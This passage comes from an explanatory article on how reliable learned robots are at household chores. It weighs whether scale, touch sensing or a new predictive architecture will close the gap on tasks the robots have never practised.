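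The later results for kitchens and cooking are single demonstrations, so they don't move either task into a higher category. Figure's dishwasher video was already the most complete attempt at that part of kitchen cleaning, but the robot handled no small cutlery and had not shown that it could work in a different kitchen. Furniture assembly was further behind. In the closest attempt, a robot positioned one type of plank while a person drove all the screws. The model car in Metaculus's definition of general AI would probably be harder still.

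Present methods can therefore make a robot reliable enough for some chores, if its makers choose the chore and give the robot extensive practice. Open-ended work also includes tasks the robot has never practised, and the best measured result on those so far is Physical Intelligence's success rate of 60% to 80%. Even at 80%, a robot would complete five new tasks in a row only about a third of the time. None of these methods has made a robot reliable against an opponent who can keep looking for new weaknesses.

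### Scale, touch or a new architecture

Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, expects learning at scale to close much of this gap. The paper on π\*0.6, which he co-wrote, calls reinforcement learning with VLAs "perhaps the most direct path" to performance good enough for real use. Hausman and Springenberg likewise see intelligence as the bottleneck and stress varied data. Figure similarly relies on recordings of human behaviour.

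Their best argument is the record of the past two years. Robots performed better in new homes as their training data grew more varied, and Ai and colleagues report the first signs that π0.7 can recombine skills for tasks it has never seen. Predictions about what robots can't do with cameras alone have also proved wrong. The creator of the robot challenges told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" robots with simple grippers and no sense of touch. Neither spreading peanut butter nor turning a key turned out to need force sensing.

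Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, argued in a 2025 essay that humanoid robots won't learn dexterity from videos of people. People rely heavily on touch, and a video doesn't record how hard a hand is pressing. A camera may miss a slipping glass until it is too late to tighten the grip. The robot's results with the key and the peanut butter are evidence against a strong version of this view. But it averaged only about 52% across those challenges, so touch could still be necessary for high reliability.

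Figure's own hardware gives Brooks some support, because it suggests that even a company that believes in scale thinks its robots need more information. Figure's robot has cameras in its palms and fingertip sensors that detect forces as small as three grams. The company says these let the robot do things it couldn't do before, such as picking out a single pill or pushing exactly 5 ml from a syringe.

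Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, sees a shortage of robot data. He estimated in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model, which is far more data than anyone has collected for robots. Figure's Index grows by about 5.7 years of video a day, and at that rate it would take 48 years to reach 100,000 years of video. The comparison is crude, because an hour of video isn't equivalent to an hour of reading, and collection may speed up. But Index contains no robot movements, so the gap in directly usable data is larger.

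Goldberg recommends using conventional engineering to make robots useful now and collecting data while they work. Physical Intelligence's partners already do something close to this, so his disagreement with Levine is mostly about how much engineering robots need in the meantime.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, proposed a different architecture in 2022, in which machines predict the consequences of their actions in an abstract form and use those predictions to plan. His argument is strongest for new tasks, because a robot that can predict what an action will do doesn't need a demonstration of every useful sequence of actions. *JEPA-WAM* uses his method of prediction but omits the planning, so its small gain isn't evidence for or against his proposal.

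Better experiments could distinguish between these views. To test Brooks's claim, engineers could train the same robot with and without fingertip sensors and compare failure rates on keys, wet glasses and other tasks that depend on force. If the robot succeeded 99.9% of the time with cameras alone, touch would not be the obstacle. To test LeCun's claim, they could train a planner and a VLA on the same data and compare them on tasks new to both.

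The dispute over scale depends on how failures on unpractised tasks fall as data increase. If each doubling of the data removes a similar share of the remaining failures, Levine's approach could work with enough data. If the success rate levels off at 90%, robots need something besides more data. The companies with the largest datasets produced most of the existing curves, which measure performance on familiar chores in new homes. Since October 2026, some outside developers have been able to fine-tune Physical Intelligence's models for their own robots through a beta service, so they could measure failures on tasks the company did not choose.
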